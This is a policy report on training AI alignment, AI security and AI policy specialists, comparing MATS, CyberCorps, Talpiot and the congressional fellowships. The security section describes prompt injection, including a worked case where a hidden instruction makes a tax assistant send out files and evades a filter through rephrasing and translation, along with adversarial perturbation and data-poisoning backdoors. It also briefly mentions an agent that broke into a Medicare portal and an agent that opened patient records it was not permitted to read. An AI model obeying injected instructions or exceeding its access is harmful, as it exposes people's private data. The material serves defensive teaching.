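BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses for people at an earlier stage. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, credits it with training more than 7,000 people since 2022, hundreds of whom now work at organisations such as Anthropic. Even 900 would be only 13% of the total, which is acceptable for an introductory course. A country could use such courses before its own programme begins, so that people can find out whether the subject interests them before they leave a job to pursue it.

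Computing budgets at MATS have risen fast. The program offered $12,000 for the 12 weeks of summer 2026, or about $4,000 a month. By autumn it offered $8,000 a month, and for winter 2027 it doubled the maximum again for technical projects. A country shouldn't copy these amounts for every trainee. The lie-detection project would need one rented processor for 300 hours, which would cost $900 at $3 an hour. Projects that train large models or run thousands of agents cost far more, so it makes sense to set each project's budget after the supervisor has seen the plan.

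MATS tells fellows to count on an hour a week with their mentor, or 12 hours over a 12-week programme, although some mentors offer two or three hours a week. Research managers partly make up for this limited time by meeting most fellows weekly and helping them when they get stuck. MATS also has 100 mentors for 120 fellows, whereas the example country starts with six supervisors for 18 trainees, or three each. One MATS mentor meets each fellow for an hour and the whole group for two hours every week. A supervisor with three trainees would need five hours a week to do the same. If the supervisor spent a third of a 40-hour week on training, that would leave about eight hours to check code and drafts for mistakes.

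The company fellowships are well funded but of limited use to a small country. Anthropic pays fellows about $16,700 a month, but it accepts only people with the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and doesn't sponsor visas. Anthropic also reports that over 35% of past fellows have joined it full-time, so a government that sends its best trainee there has a fair chance of losing that person to the company.

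OpenAI gives its fellows no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and the same paid services as other outside developers. A country can therefore train people domestically to do similar work if it can find supervisors.

MATS is easier to enter from abroad, since it arranges American visas and now runs three cohorts a year. But applications for the January 2027 cohort closed in September 2026, so anyone the example country recruits in early 2027 would have to wait for a later one.

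### What the placement figures prove

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports MATS's claim that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to AI safety work. The review also cites a tally across several programmes with a similar result, but says short or remote programmes probably do worse. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations in the field.

A voluntary survey of alumni in late 2025 received 123 responses. An unsigned analysis treats the MATS results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply. The analysis is also inconsistent about the share working at AI safety organisations, which is 83% or more in every cohort in its table but 50–80% or more in its summary.

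An earlier MATS follow-up found a lower figure. About five months after the spring 2024 programme, 61% of the fellows in its extension were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some related work. A third of the group were pursuing independent research, which may mean they had a grant but no employer. MATS had already chosen to fund these fellows for longer. The 61% figure is close to the 60% placement rate in the headcount model, and a country would need a better reason than MATS's headline figure to plan for 80%.

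Even an accurate placement rate would not measure the programme's counterfactual effect, because some trainees might have entered the field without it. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in the field, a placement rate of 80%. The programme added 15 people if 65 of them would have got there anyway, but 60 if only 20 would have.

The more selective a programme is, the more likely it is that its alumni succeed because of who was admitted rather than what they were taught. A fellowship that accepts under 3% of applicants, as many do, can choose people who already have publications, good references and a firm intention to work in the field, and whom other employers also want. MATS and ARENA are slightly less selective, but the problem is much the same. According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer programme and about 120 got offers,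 or 5.5%. ARENA's rate was between 5% and 6%, depending on which of its two figures for offers is right. The 63 or so people on MATS's waiting list would make a fairer comparison group than the general public.

People who finish a course may have found their jobs independently of it, as ARENA's results show. Of the 26 people who finished in June 2026, six had a full-time AI safety job to go to, and ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before the course began. It claims a direct effect only for two others, who had entered hiring processes because of the course. Eight of the 26 had come to the course from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

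In 2023, MATS asked its fellows what they might have done that summer without the programme. Half said independent research, 46% said studying on their own and 41% said working at a technology company, though they could choose several answers. Many were evidently heading for the field already, so the programme's main effect on them may have been to get them there sooner or better prepared. In its 2024 alumni study, MATS also collected accounts of new organisations that alumni credited to the programme, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *Talent Constraints* treats that study as evidence of a significant counterfactual effect. It may well be right about the founders, since one new organisation can employ dozens of people, but the evidence consists of alumni judging their own careers.

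In the late-2025 survey, 32 people said MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by giving them a reference from their mentor. A better CV or reference helps one candidate beat another to the same job, but it may not enlarge the field. A country that hires its own trainees already knows them, so it should judge its training only by the skills they gain.

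Publication figures need similar care. Anthropic said in earlier recruitment notices that over 80% of fellows had produced papers, and it says on its current page that more than 65% of over 200 fellows have published work. The drop doesn't prove that quality fell, because recent fellows may not have had time to publish, or the figures may count different things. The research can be good. In one project, fellows found that a model trained on number sequences written by another model could pick up that model's preference for owls, even though the numbers had no visible connection with owls. But Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, so readers can't tell from a paper alone how much of the thinking the fellow did.

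For a government, the effect also depends on where people would otherwise have worked. If someone tests models for her own country instead of joining an American company, her country gains a specialist, even though the worldwide field is no larger.

### Choosing trainees whom others miss

A country needs more than application forms to find the good people whom the fellowships turn away. The MATS selection analysis found that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three MATS cohorts. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did afterwards. However, mentors rated only the people who had been admitted, most of whom had probably done well on the test, so it may still be useful for rejecting people who can't program.

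The analysis also found that mentors' ratings of different qualities tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors were recording a general impression. A supervisor who gives a trainee 7 out of 10 for judgement hasn't explained what the trainee got wrong. Asking the supervisor to list the trainee's three worst mistakes, and who found them, would give the next person who works with the trainee more useful information.

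The country can use the first 12 weeks to help select researchers. It might admit 30 people to the foundations stage and, after they have tried to reproduce a paper, choose 18 of them for supervised places. Teaching assistants can run most of this stage, so the extra 12 people would take up little of the supervisors' time. Those not chosen would need pay for the 12 weeks and honest advice about other training, since some may be better suited to security or policy.

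### Singapore's apprenticeships

Singapore has run a similar state-funded programme since 2018, although it trains AI engineers rather than alignment researchers. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, couldn't hire enough Singaporeans with the skills it needed, so it began to train them. It designed the AI Apprenticeship Programme as two months of intensive training followed by seven months on a real project. The apprenticeship now lasts six or nine months and pays S$4,000 a month, according to the National University of Singapore's notice *Information Session 2*.

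The projects come from organisations that want an AI system built. Apprentices build it under AI Singapore's full-time engineers, and the sponsoring organisation can then hire them, as AI Singapore's *Reflecting on 5 Years of AIAP's Growth and Impact* describes. Sponsors can see how an apprentice works over several months before offering a job.

According to Vertical Institute, a training company, the programme's first intake admitted 13 of 157 applicants, and by 2025 a single intake admitted 66 of 434. The acceptance rate almost doubled, from 8% to 15%, although Vertical Institute presents the figures as growing competition. The programme had produced more than 400 graduates by the time MDDI, the digital ministry, reported on it to parliament. It accepted a far larger share of applicants than the alignment fellowships do.

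The ministry said that over 85% of graduates took AI engineering jobs across the economy and the remaining 15% joined AI Singapore. The programme advertises a placement rate of over 90% within six months. In February 2026 the MP Kenneth Tiong asked how much of that rate came from AI Singapore hiring its own graduates (MDDI, 2026). The question was fair, because an organisation can raise its placement rate by hiring graduates who can't find work elsewhere. In the example country, though, the training is meant to fill jobs inside the institute. Fifteen percent of 400 graduates is 60 people, and some of them could train later apprentices.

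The stipend, the real project and the sponsor who may hire would all work for alignment training. For instance, an institute's testing team could sponsor the lie-detection project and use the result. The method of judging the work would be harder to carry over. A company can tell whether the system it asked for works, but a lie detector can score well in a test and still fail on a model that lies without being instructed to. Alignment trainees therefore need supervisors who can find flaws in an apparently good result, and such supervisors are scarcer than engineers.

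Singapore's graduates could also work for employers across the economy, while an alignment researcher in a small country may have only the institute and one or two universities to choose from. Singapore took about seven years to grow its intake from 13 apprentices to 66, more than twice as long as the example country has.

### Where the training fails

A project can be too short, or too closely planned by the supervisor, to show whether the trainee can work alone. Many MATS mentors propose or assign the project, which is sensible for a beginner, but the good idea behind a successful project may then have been the mentor's. The managers whom MATS interviewed had the same worry about three-month fellowships. The MATS extension gives people longer, but it accepts about 80% of applicants, and in 2023 mentors rated their keenness for a fellow to continue at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows.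 Employers can't learn much from an extension that almost everybody passes. The example country needs outside readers who are willing to fail trainees, and it needs to offer those who fail a second attempt or a supporting job.

Weak supervision is harder to spot, because the trainee still produces results. If no one had asked what the model knew, the lie-detection trainee would have reported 61% and the institute would have believed it. In 2023, 61% of fellows told MATS that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor, so a trainee whose supervisor is often away loses much of the year's value. Each trainee should have a second supervisor who reads her code at least once a month. A research manager can keep the schedule and notice when meetings stop, but can't replace either supervisor.

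Some trainees do well but find no job afterwards. MATS found that fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme saw funding as a bigger obstacle to an alignment career at the end than at the start, and more than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle. A government can remove both obstacles by approving the posts before it recruits trainees, and by filling them based on trainees' work during the extension, without waiting for a journal or conference to accept a paper. At a 60% placement rate, seven of the first 18 trainees would not take one of the country's posts. If that is because the finance ministry hasn't approved the salaries, the supervisors will have spent much of 2027 training staff for other employers.

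## Training AI security specialists through scholarships tied to government service

Many engineers who protect ordinary computer systems could become AI security specialists after about a year of retraining. The example country needs 30 specialists and can look for candidates in its banks, telephone companies and government departments. Students take longer to train, but a government can pay for their degrees and require them to do public work in return. The United States has done this in cybersecurity since 2001 through its CyberCorps programme. The programme found jobs for nearly all its graduates until 2025, when federal agencies withdrew job offers and left scholars facing six-figure debts.

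### What AI adds to a security engineer's job

A security engineer knows how to limit who can reach a system, keep its software up to date, read its logs and respond to a break-in. AI systems need all of this, since attackers can steal model weights over the same networks as any other file. But the engineer usually has little experience with software whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules a programmer wrote.

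A well-written program keeps instructions apart from data. If someone types a command into the box for a surname, the database stores it as a surname. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence hidden in a letter that it was supposed to summarise. This attack is called prompt injection. An engineer can often close an ordinary flaw for good, but training a model to resist injected instructions only makes the attack succeed less often. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker makes 300 independent ones. The chance that at least one succeeds is

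1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Attackers can also make changes to an input that are too small to notice. Take a filter that scores files with the same kind of formula as the lie detector, *s* = *w* · *x* + *b*, and blocks a file when *s* is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every feature of the file by a small amount *ε*, in whichever direction lowers the score. The total drop is

*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

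With 1,000 features, weights that average 0.1 in size and an *ε* of 0.02, the score falls by 2, which may be enough to let the file through. Most real filters are more complicated, but related attacks work on them too.

An attacker who plants documents in a model's training data may also be able to train it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. An engineer who inspects the code will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the weights. The engineer also has to guard against the model itself, since no human attacker directed the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

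American universities have begun to turn these subjects into courses with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs CyberCorps with two other federal agencies. NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) describes a project at Towson University in which 12 lead authors from nine institutions defined two programmes of study, one on securing AI systems and the other on using AI for conventional cybersecurity. A country that wants specialists in securing AI should check that it is funding the first kind of programme, because an engineer who uses AI to sort alarms may not know how to protect a model. NSF has also paid for six ten-week courses, including one on alignment and one on making AI robust against manipulation. Teachers can shorten them, which would suit people who already have jobs.

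### Retraining an engineer already in government

Suppose an engineer has spent eight years defending the tax office's network. He could take the six-week foundations course with the alignment trainees, spend ten weeks learning to attack and defend AI systems, and then work on real systems under a supervisor for the remaining 36 weeks. The retraining takes a year, as in the headcount model, but he does useful work for more than half of it.

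In the ten-week course, the student attacks a copy of an assistant that reads taxpayers' letters and looks up their files. He hides an instruction in one letter to send the latest file to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction in 14 of 200 runs, or 7%. He first tries a filter that blocks the wording, a remedy he has used against spam. The assistant now follows the instruction in only one of 200 runs, and he thinks he has nearly solved the problem.

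At his supervisor's request, he rephrases the instruction and translates it into another language, and the success rate goes back up to 6%. He then requires a clerk's approval before the assistant can send anything outside the office, and lets it open only the file of the person who wrote the letter. The model still attempts to follow the instruction in about 6% of runs, but no file leaves the office.

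The remedy that worked was ordinary access control, which the engineer understood before the course began. He still had to learn not to trust the filter's good result. A student would have to learn both, so an experienced engineer can retrain faster. For his final exam, two outside specialists could give him an unfamiliar system with several planted weaknesses, including at least one that he can contain but not remove. He should have to find them, rank them by the damage they could do, and say which ones he couldn't fix.

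For a government employee who wants to retrain, the employer may be a bigger obstacle than the coursework. A 2022 American law let federal cybersecurity staff spend six to 12 months at another agency to learn new skills. According to MeriTalk's *GAO* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, found that agencies advertised at least 106 places and received 634 applications, but only eight employees moved. Applicants often lacked their own agency's approval, some weren't qualified, and agencies often preferred to rotate staff internally. The personnel office has since halted the scheme, citing its budget.

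There were about six applications for every place, so the staff were evidently keen, but a manager who released an engineer lost him for up to a year. The example country should get the manager's consent before it advertises a place, and pay for a temporary replacement. It could also let the engineer return to the tax office afterwards to check the AI systems there, since that is one of the jobs it needs specialists for.

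### How CyberCorps works

CyberCorps began with 31 students in 2001. By October 2025, 6,146 had enrolled and 5,341 had graduated, and the programme had spread to 106 universities and colleges. Its budget was about $63 million in fiscal 2024 and $72 million in fiscal 2025.

NSF gives the money to universities, which choose students on merit and pay their tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, each student must work in government cybersecurity for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. Students also do summer internships in government. After graduation they have 18 months to start a qualifying job and five years to complete their service.

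NSF (2023) requires at least 70% of scholars to work in federal executive agencies. No more than 20% may work for other public bodies, such as state governments and federally funded research centres, and up to 10% may teach at participating universities. Federal agencies can hire scholars without the usual competition.

If a graduate doesn't find a qualifying job in time, the grant becomes a loan, with interest charged from the date of the award. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, the 2026 call for proposals, offers a graduate student $37,000 to live on, a $6,000 professional allowance and free tuition each year. If tuition costs $20,000 a year, two years of support come to $126,000.

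NSF can postpone the obligation for further study, family or medical leave, military service or other exceptional circumstances. It can cancel the obligation for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship, but rarely does. Of the 21 releases NSF counts between 2018 and 2025, 11 were partial and three were requests still awaiting a decision. No clause cancels the debt just because the government has stopped hiring.

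### What the record proves

NSF reports that it has placed 95.3% of graduates (4,724 of 4,959), but this excludes another 410 who were still looking for a job. Including them lowers the rate to about 88%. Excluding recent graduates made little difference in normal times, because more than 80% of those hired since 2015 started work within six months. It matters more during a hiring freeze, because the rate then leaves out the graduates who are struggling to find work.

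The table shows the change using NSF's figures for selected years. The last column counts all graduates with a recorded outcome, including those still looking for a job.

| Year of enrolment | Placed | Still looking | Released or repaying | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 25 | 0 | 6 | 81% |
| 2002 | 95 | 0 | 17 | 85% |
| 2003 | 196 | 0 | 18 | 92% |
| 2008 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2014 | 252 | 0 | 15 | 94% |
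| 2018 | 308 | 2 | 11 | 96% |
| 2019 | 312 | 11 | 8 | 94% |
| 2020 | 258 | 47 | 4 | 83% |
| 2021 | 155 | 86 | 2 | 64% |

The programme also had trouble at the start. NSF released 38 graduates of the first three intakes from their service obligation, probably because agencies weren't yet used to hiring them. A country starting a new national scheme should expect similar trouble, and the example country doesn't have time to run three intakes before solving it.

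The last two rows are less reliable. NSF's own rate for the 2021 intake is 96%, which can't include the 86 people still looking. The yearly figures add up to 4,056 placements, 668 fewer than the printed total. NSF also lists 462 of the 463 students who enrolled in 2023 as still studying in October 2025, although many must have finished a two-year master's degree by then. The true rate for 2021 could therefore be well above or below 64%.

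Graduates who turn down government work have to repay the scholarship, which raises the placement rate. A high rate in a given year therefore doesn't prove that the training was good. MATS fellows face no repayment penalty, so their placement rate is a poor comparison.

Supervisors seem happy with the graduates. In the latest evaluation, 72% said they were better employees than others in similar jobs, and 92% were satisfied with the interns. But the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, carried out the evaluation and also helps run the programme. The evaluation had no comparison group, even though universities had chosen these students on merit. NSF could follow applicants who narrowly missed a scholarship and see how many joined the government anyway. Some scholars interviewed in CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled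 rug on them* had already wanted government careers, while others had mainly wanted someone to pay for their degree. The programme's effect on government recruitment depends on how many scholars are in each group, and nobody has published a count. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that interviewed the programme's campus heads, noted how little public research there was on it.

It is also unclear how long graduates stay in government. NSF surveyed one group that had finished its required service within the past year and another that had finished one to eight years earlier. NSF's results for the first group contain two misprinted percentages and give a total of 187 for answers that add up to 184. The shares below are calculated from the counts of answers.

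| Time in first post | Finished service in the past year (184 people) | Finished one to eight years earlier (440 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| 1–2 years | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| 2–3 years | 39.7% | 22.3% |
| 3–4 years | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| 4–5 years | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| 5 years or more | 0.5% | 15.0% |

Just over half of the second group spent at least three years in their first post, which is encouraging because most scholars had to serve for less time than that. But the survey doesn't measure attrition, because it counted people who changed jobs within the same agency as having left their post, and some of the first group may still have been in their first post when they answered. By May 2025, OPM had changed its student database to collect better data. A new programme should record attrition from its first graduate onwards.

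As a model for the example country, CyberCorps's biggest weakness is that it has produced so few teachers. Only about 3.5% of its graduates between 2018 and 2025 took doctorates, and of all 4,724 people placed, 16 became university teachers of cybersecurity, though the rules would have allowed hundreds. CSET found that the programme's heads wanted more doctoral students, but it warned that nobody knew how many the government needed, since people with doctorates made up less than 2% of federal cybersecurity staff. Most AI security posts don't require a doctorate either, but the country needs more supervisors, so it should favour applicants who want to teach and let teaching count as service.

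### When the government stopped hiring

The contract protected the government against students who took the money and left. In 2025 the government itself failed to provide the jobs.

From February, as the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce, agencies including NASA and the health department cancelled job offers to scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. In July OPM emailed scholars, urging them to "get creative" in their job search and reminding them that jobs with government contractors didn't count. In August the organisers cancelled the next January's career fair, which 946 students had attended in 2025. Students told CyberScoop that some agencies at a September fair had no jobs to offer, and that a replacement fair planned for October never took place. The White House also proposed cutting the programme's funding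 by 65%.

NSF paused new enrolments in autumn 2025 and resumed them in January 2026. Its records up to October show 64 new scholars for 2025, compared with 477 for the whole of 2024. Even if all agencies start hiring again, they will have fewer graduates to choose from in 2027 and 2028.

One student at Indiana University told Route Fifty that they already owed more than $100,000 and now faced another $150,000. About 250 scholars organised to seek help, and many looked for legal ways out of their contracts. A former White House official worried that professors would stop recommending the programme to their best students. That damage could outlast the freeze, because universities would have no more reason to trust the government's promises than they do now.

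In November, OPM said that once the government shutdown ended, it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). A spokesperson added that no scholars had yet been moved into repayment, as MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* reported. The spokesperson presumably meant only people caught by the freeze, since NSF lists 170 graduates from earlier and later intakes under repayment.

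In December 2025 the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, announced about 100 places for scholars, as Route Fifty reported in *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). It cancelled the summer internships in April 2026 because its parent department had gone about two months without funding. One official apologised to students for "the run-around this process has now given you two years in a row", according to Government Executive's *CyberCorps summer internships canceled by cybersecurity agency amid DHS funding lapse*.

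In summer 2025, 27 universities partly made up for missing internships by giving 76 scholars paid research work under their own professors. A small country could set aside money for the same purpose, so that students still gain experience when a ministry cancels its plans.

The government has since tried to restart hiring. OPM created a cybersecurity job in Tech Force, its scheme of two-year posts for early-career technologists, and sought CyberCorps scholars for it. On 30 July, in its *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, OPM told agencies to reserve posts and money for technology staff and early-career recruits. The guidance recommended the scholarship programme as a source of recruits, and agencies had to submit their plans by 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. In a separate memo, OPM counted 1,829 qualified technology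 candidates, including scholars, whom agencies could hire immediately. This figure does not show how many scholars have found work.

It is unclear whether OPM and NSF granted the mass deferment. In April, Government Executive still described the deferment as a plan and reported that the 18-month limit was part of the contract. Without an extension, someone who graduated in May 2025 has until November 2026.

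### The redesign as CyberAICorps

In February 2026 NSF invited universities to apply to the programme under a new name, CyberAICorps. Each university must choose one of two focus areas. The first prepares security experts to use AI and requires at least four cybersecurity courses and two AI courses. The second prepares AI experts to protect AI systems and requires at least four AI courses and two cybersecurity courses.

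The example country should copy the second focus area, but with tougher requirements. Two cybersecurity courses can introduce access control and incident response, but a student could pass both without ever defending a working system. According to NSF's *FAQ*, a university in the first focus area can even count AI material inside its cybersecurity courses as a separate AI course if it justifies this. A list of required tasks would be harder to weaken than a required number of courses. Every scholar should have to attack a model, limit what an AI agent can do on a network, and protect a model's weights from colleagues who try to steal them.

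NSF made its first awards to 14 universities on 28 July, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. Some of the project titles NSF published, such as Arizona State's "AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Scholars Program", suggest more interest in using AI than in protecting it, though titles are weak evidence. Most students will need two or three years to finish, so nobody can judge how well the programme works before about 2028.

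The new terms don't fix the problem that scholars faced in 2025. Scholars must still find their own internships and jobs, and repay the money if they fail to do so. Universities can't use the grant to pay for internships, because NSF expects government bodies to fund them.

### Israel's Talpiot programme

Israel's armed forces have run a much more demanding scheme, Talpiot, since 1979. They choose around 50 school-leavers a year from thousands of candidates. The recruits spend about three years studying subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, alongside military training. They then serve for roughly six more years, mostly in military research and development, whereas a CyberCorps scholar with three years of support owes only three years of work.

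Talpiot graduates don't have to search for a qualifying job, because the organisation that trains them also employs them. This is the part of the programme most worth copying, and a national AI institute could do so by choosing its own scholars, giving them summer work and reserving a job for each.

Talpiot's selection process and long service would be harder to copy. Israel drafts most of its young people, so the armed forces can test them before they choose a career, and the recruits would have owed two or three years of service anyway. A country without conscription that asked 18-year-olds to commit nine years would probably attract few of the people it wanted. Talpiot is also too slow for the 2029 target, since students who began in 2027 would still be finishing their degrees in 2030. Its alumni have founded successful technology companies, but, as with MATS, selection may explain much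 of that success.

### Terms for a sound contract

Scholarships can supply only a few of the 30 security specialists by the end of 2029. A student who starts a one-year master's degree in September 2027 can graduate in 2028 and complete a year of supervised work in autumn 2029. A student who starts a two-year degree at the same time would only just have begun work by then. The country should therefore rely mainly on retrained engineers and offer a few scholarships, perhaps six in the first year, to people who already have a degree in computing.

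As with the alignment trainees, the finance ministry should approve a post for every scholarship before it is offered. Students told CyberScoop that the government should have a job for every scholarship it offers. This requirement limits the number of scholarships, but a graduate without a post could end up in debt.

Each side should bear the risks it controls. A student should repay her scholarship if she drops out, doesn't apply for government jobs or turns down a suitable offer. The government controls hiring, so it should cancel the debt if it makes no suitable offer in time. If it awards six scholarships of $60,000 each and a hiring freeze then eliminates three of the six posts, cancelling those three debts costs it $180,000. The government can absorb that far more easily than three new graduates can each find $60,000.

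Some graduates might fail their interviews on purpose to have their debt cancelled and take a better-paid job at a company. To prevent this, the contract can specify the type of work, location and minimum salary of the government post in advance. A graduate who declined that post would have to repay the debt. The institute wouldn't interview graduates again, so they couldn't avoid repayment by performing badly. It would have to choose its scholars carefully, since it could turn them away later only if they failed the degree or broke the rules that apply to all staff.

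| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Graduate declines the post described in the contract | She repays the scholarship |
| Graduate leaves partway through her service | She repays the share she hasn't served |
| Government offers no suitable post within 12 months of graduation | Government cancels the debt |
| Government withdraws the post after she has started | Government cancels the rest of the debt |
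| Government refuses a security clearance although she answered honestly | She serves in a post that needs no clearance, or the debt ends |
| Government moves her to unrelated work for more than three months | She may leave without repaying |

The last row deals with another complaint from 2025, when one scholar told CyberScoop that several others had been forced into immigration work during internships, although they had signed up for something else. Security clearances also cause avoidable delays, and CSET recommended starting them before graduation. The example country could start them in the first term, so that a student who is refused has time to change her plans.

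Required service needs to last longer than it does in America. Graduates need close supervision for their first year, so if a one-year scholarship required only one year of service, they could leave just as they became able to work independently. Three years of service would give the country two years of independent work. For a retrained engineer, who has kept his salary and brings years of experience, two years of service after training would be fair. If a graduate leaves after 24 of her 36 months, she should repay a third of the scholarship, with interest only from the day she leaves.

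The contract should also allow service with a wide range of employers, including the regulator, hospitals, electricity companies and universities. During a hiring freeze, contractor jobs on public systems, which OPM refused to count as service, should qualify too. The graduate would still protect the same systems, and the government could hire her directly when it had the money.

The contract should set a date on which a graduate's debt is cancelled automatically unless the government has offered her a job, so that relief doesn't depend on staff being available to process a request. In autumn 2025, American graduates needed NSF to grant them more time, but the government shutdown had closed the agency, and its automated reply to a reporter said that staff wouldn't be responding.

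## Training policy specialists by placing them in government

The example country needs 25 policy specialists, and 18 of them will enforce the AI law, advise ministers or draft rules. They have to know enough about AI to question a test report, and enough about government to know who must agree before a rule changes. Officials usually lack the technical knowledge, while engineers lack the knowledge of government, which the MATS interviewees named as the main gap among policy candidates. American fellowships have placed scientists in government offices since 1973, and the country can copy much of their method.

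### From a test result to a licensing condition

Suppose the country's AI law requires public hospitals to use only licensed AI agents. The national AI institute has tested an agent that books appointments. In 2 of 400 runs (0.5%), the agent tried to open a patient record it had no permission to read. The ministry wants to allow this in no more than 1% of runs and asks a trainee to write the license condition.

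She starts with the statistics. When a test finds two failures in *n* runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6.3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 400 runs that is 1.6%, so the test doesn't prove that the agent meets the limit. The institute would need about 630 runs with no more than two failures. She also finds that the agent didn't have the same permissions in the test as it would have in a hospital, because the test network held 50 invented records and a hospital's system holds two million real ones.

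The 1% limit is a worse problem, because if hospitals run the agent 20,000 times a day, it permits 200 attempts a day to open the wrong record. She copies the engineer at the tax office, who got better protection by restricting what his assistant could reach. Her draft allows the agent to open only the record of the patient whose appointment it is booking. It also requires the company to repeat the test, with at least 630 runs, whenever it changes the model.

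An official points out that the law lets the regulator impose conditions only on the company, while the hospitals control access to records. The specialist rewrites the condition so that the company may not switch the agent on until the hospital confirms the restriction in writing. The health ministry objects that 40 hospitals already use the agent and need six months to change their systems. The regulator's lawyers want a written reason for the figure of 630, because the company can appeal. She settles on a six-month transition, during which a clerk approves each request for a record, and adds a page of reasoning that a judge could follow. The task required knowledge of both law and statistics, so an engineer or a lawyer working alone might have missed one of the problems.

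### The placement year

TechCongress, an American non-profit, places technologists in congressional offices for a year. Applicants write a policy memo and go through several rounds of interviews, but they need no government experience, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Khan says it is noticeable when applicants let a chatbot write large parts of their essays. The example country could avoid this by giving each candidate a test report with a planted error and three hours in a supervised room to write a one-page note to a minister.

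The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, places experts in AI and biotechnology in government offices and think tanks. It first trains them for about ten weeks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023). The example country could leave 42 weeks for the placement and use the first ten for training as follows.

| Weeks | Subject | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | How developers train and test models; the statistics of rare failures | Run a small test and write the report |
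| 4–5 | Evaluation reports, incident reports and audits | Find the planted errors in three reports |
| 6–7 | Legal powers, appeals and foreign AI laws | Repair a condition that a company could evade |
| 8–9 | Budgets, public consultation and how ministers decide | Take a proposal through a mock cabinet committee |
| 10 | Dealing with companies; conflicts of interest | Question an engineer who plays the developer |

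Engineers already know much of the material in weeks 1 to 3, and lawyers know much of the material in weeks 6 and 7, so each group can help teach the other.

Next, the trainee needs an office. Horizon's fellows and the host offices talk before they agree on a match. A fellow may still end up doing work she hadn't planned on. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, had hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the Speaker of the House and worked on a broadband bill, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The example country should ask each office that wants a trainee to name a task with a deadline and an official who will supervise it, because an office that can't do so probably doesn't have a year's work to offer.

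For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) asked ten fellows and seven of their supervisors what such a year involves. Seven fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six on hearings, five on meetings with visitors and only two on bills. Supervisors especially valued having fellows in meetings with lobbyists, because the fellows could tell when a technical claim was wrong.

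Fellows took on serious work within two months. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. Another said that nobody in the office deliberately taught him and that he had probably made extra work for his colleagues at first. Shorr wrote that he wasn't trying to judge performance, so his interviews are useful for learning what fellows do but not how well they do it. They also suggest that placing someone in a busy office isn't enough to train them. Each trainee therefore needs both an official who assigns her work and one of the country's policy supervisors, who reads her drafts every week.

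For the final exam, two outside specialists could give the trainee an unfamiliar evaluation report and a week to turn it into a rule. A lawyer playing a regulated company would then look for a way to comply with the rule's wording without changing what the company does. If the trainee passes, she should move into a post that the finance ministry approved before her training began. American fellows are not guaranteed a post. By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

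### What the fellowships report about themselves

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs the oldest of these programmes. AAAS's *Program History* dates it to 1973, when seven fellows went to work in congressional offices. It now takes more than 250 fellows a year across all branches of the federal government, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*. The table compares it with the two newer programmes.

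| | Fellows | Who pays | What the organisation reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | More than 4,000 since 1973 | Federal agencies and scientific societies; foundations, companies and individuals for a special AI group | 76% of alumni kept advocating for a specific policy; 88% made lasting professional contacts |
| TechCongress | About 140 since its first class in 2016 | Foundations | Over two-thirds stay in the public sector |
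| Horizon | More than 85 current and former fellows by mid-2025 | Foundations and individual donors | More than 90% of alumni moved into full-time roles |

We can't tell from the AAAS figures how many alumni work in government. A professor who returned to her university after a year could still advocate for a policy and keep her contacts. Agencies evidently find the fellows useful, since NSF alone has hosted more than 395 since 2000, but that figure also counts placements.

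TechCongress has defined its two-thirds figure in two ways. On its website, it says that two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector, but its founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call that the two-thirds includes those who go to non-profit organisations. The share also depends on when fellows are counted. Houed moved from Congress to the Commerce Department and then spent 2025 helping to start a non-profit, at which point she would no longer have counted as a public servant. The count of 35 congressional hires is firmer evidence because it covers one kind of job, although it doesn't show how long people stayed.

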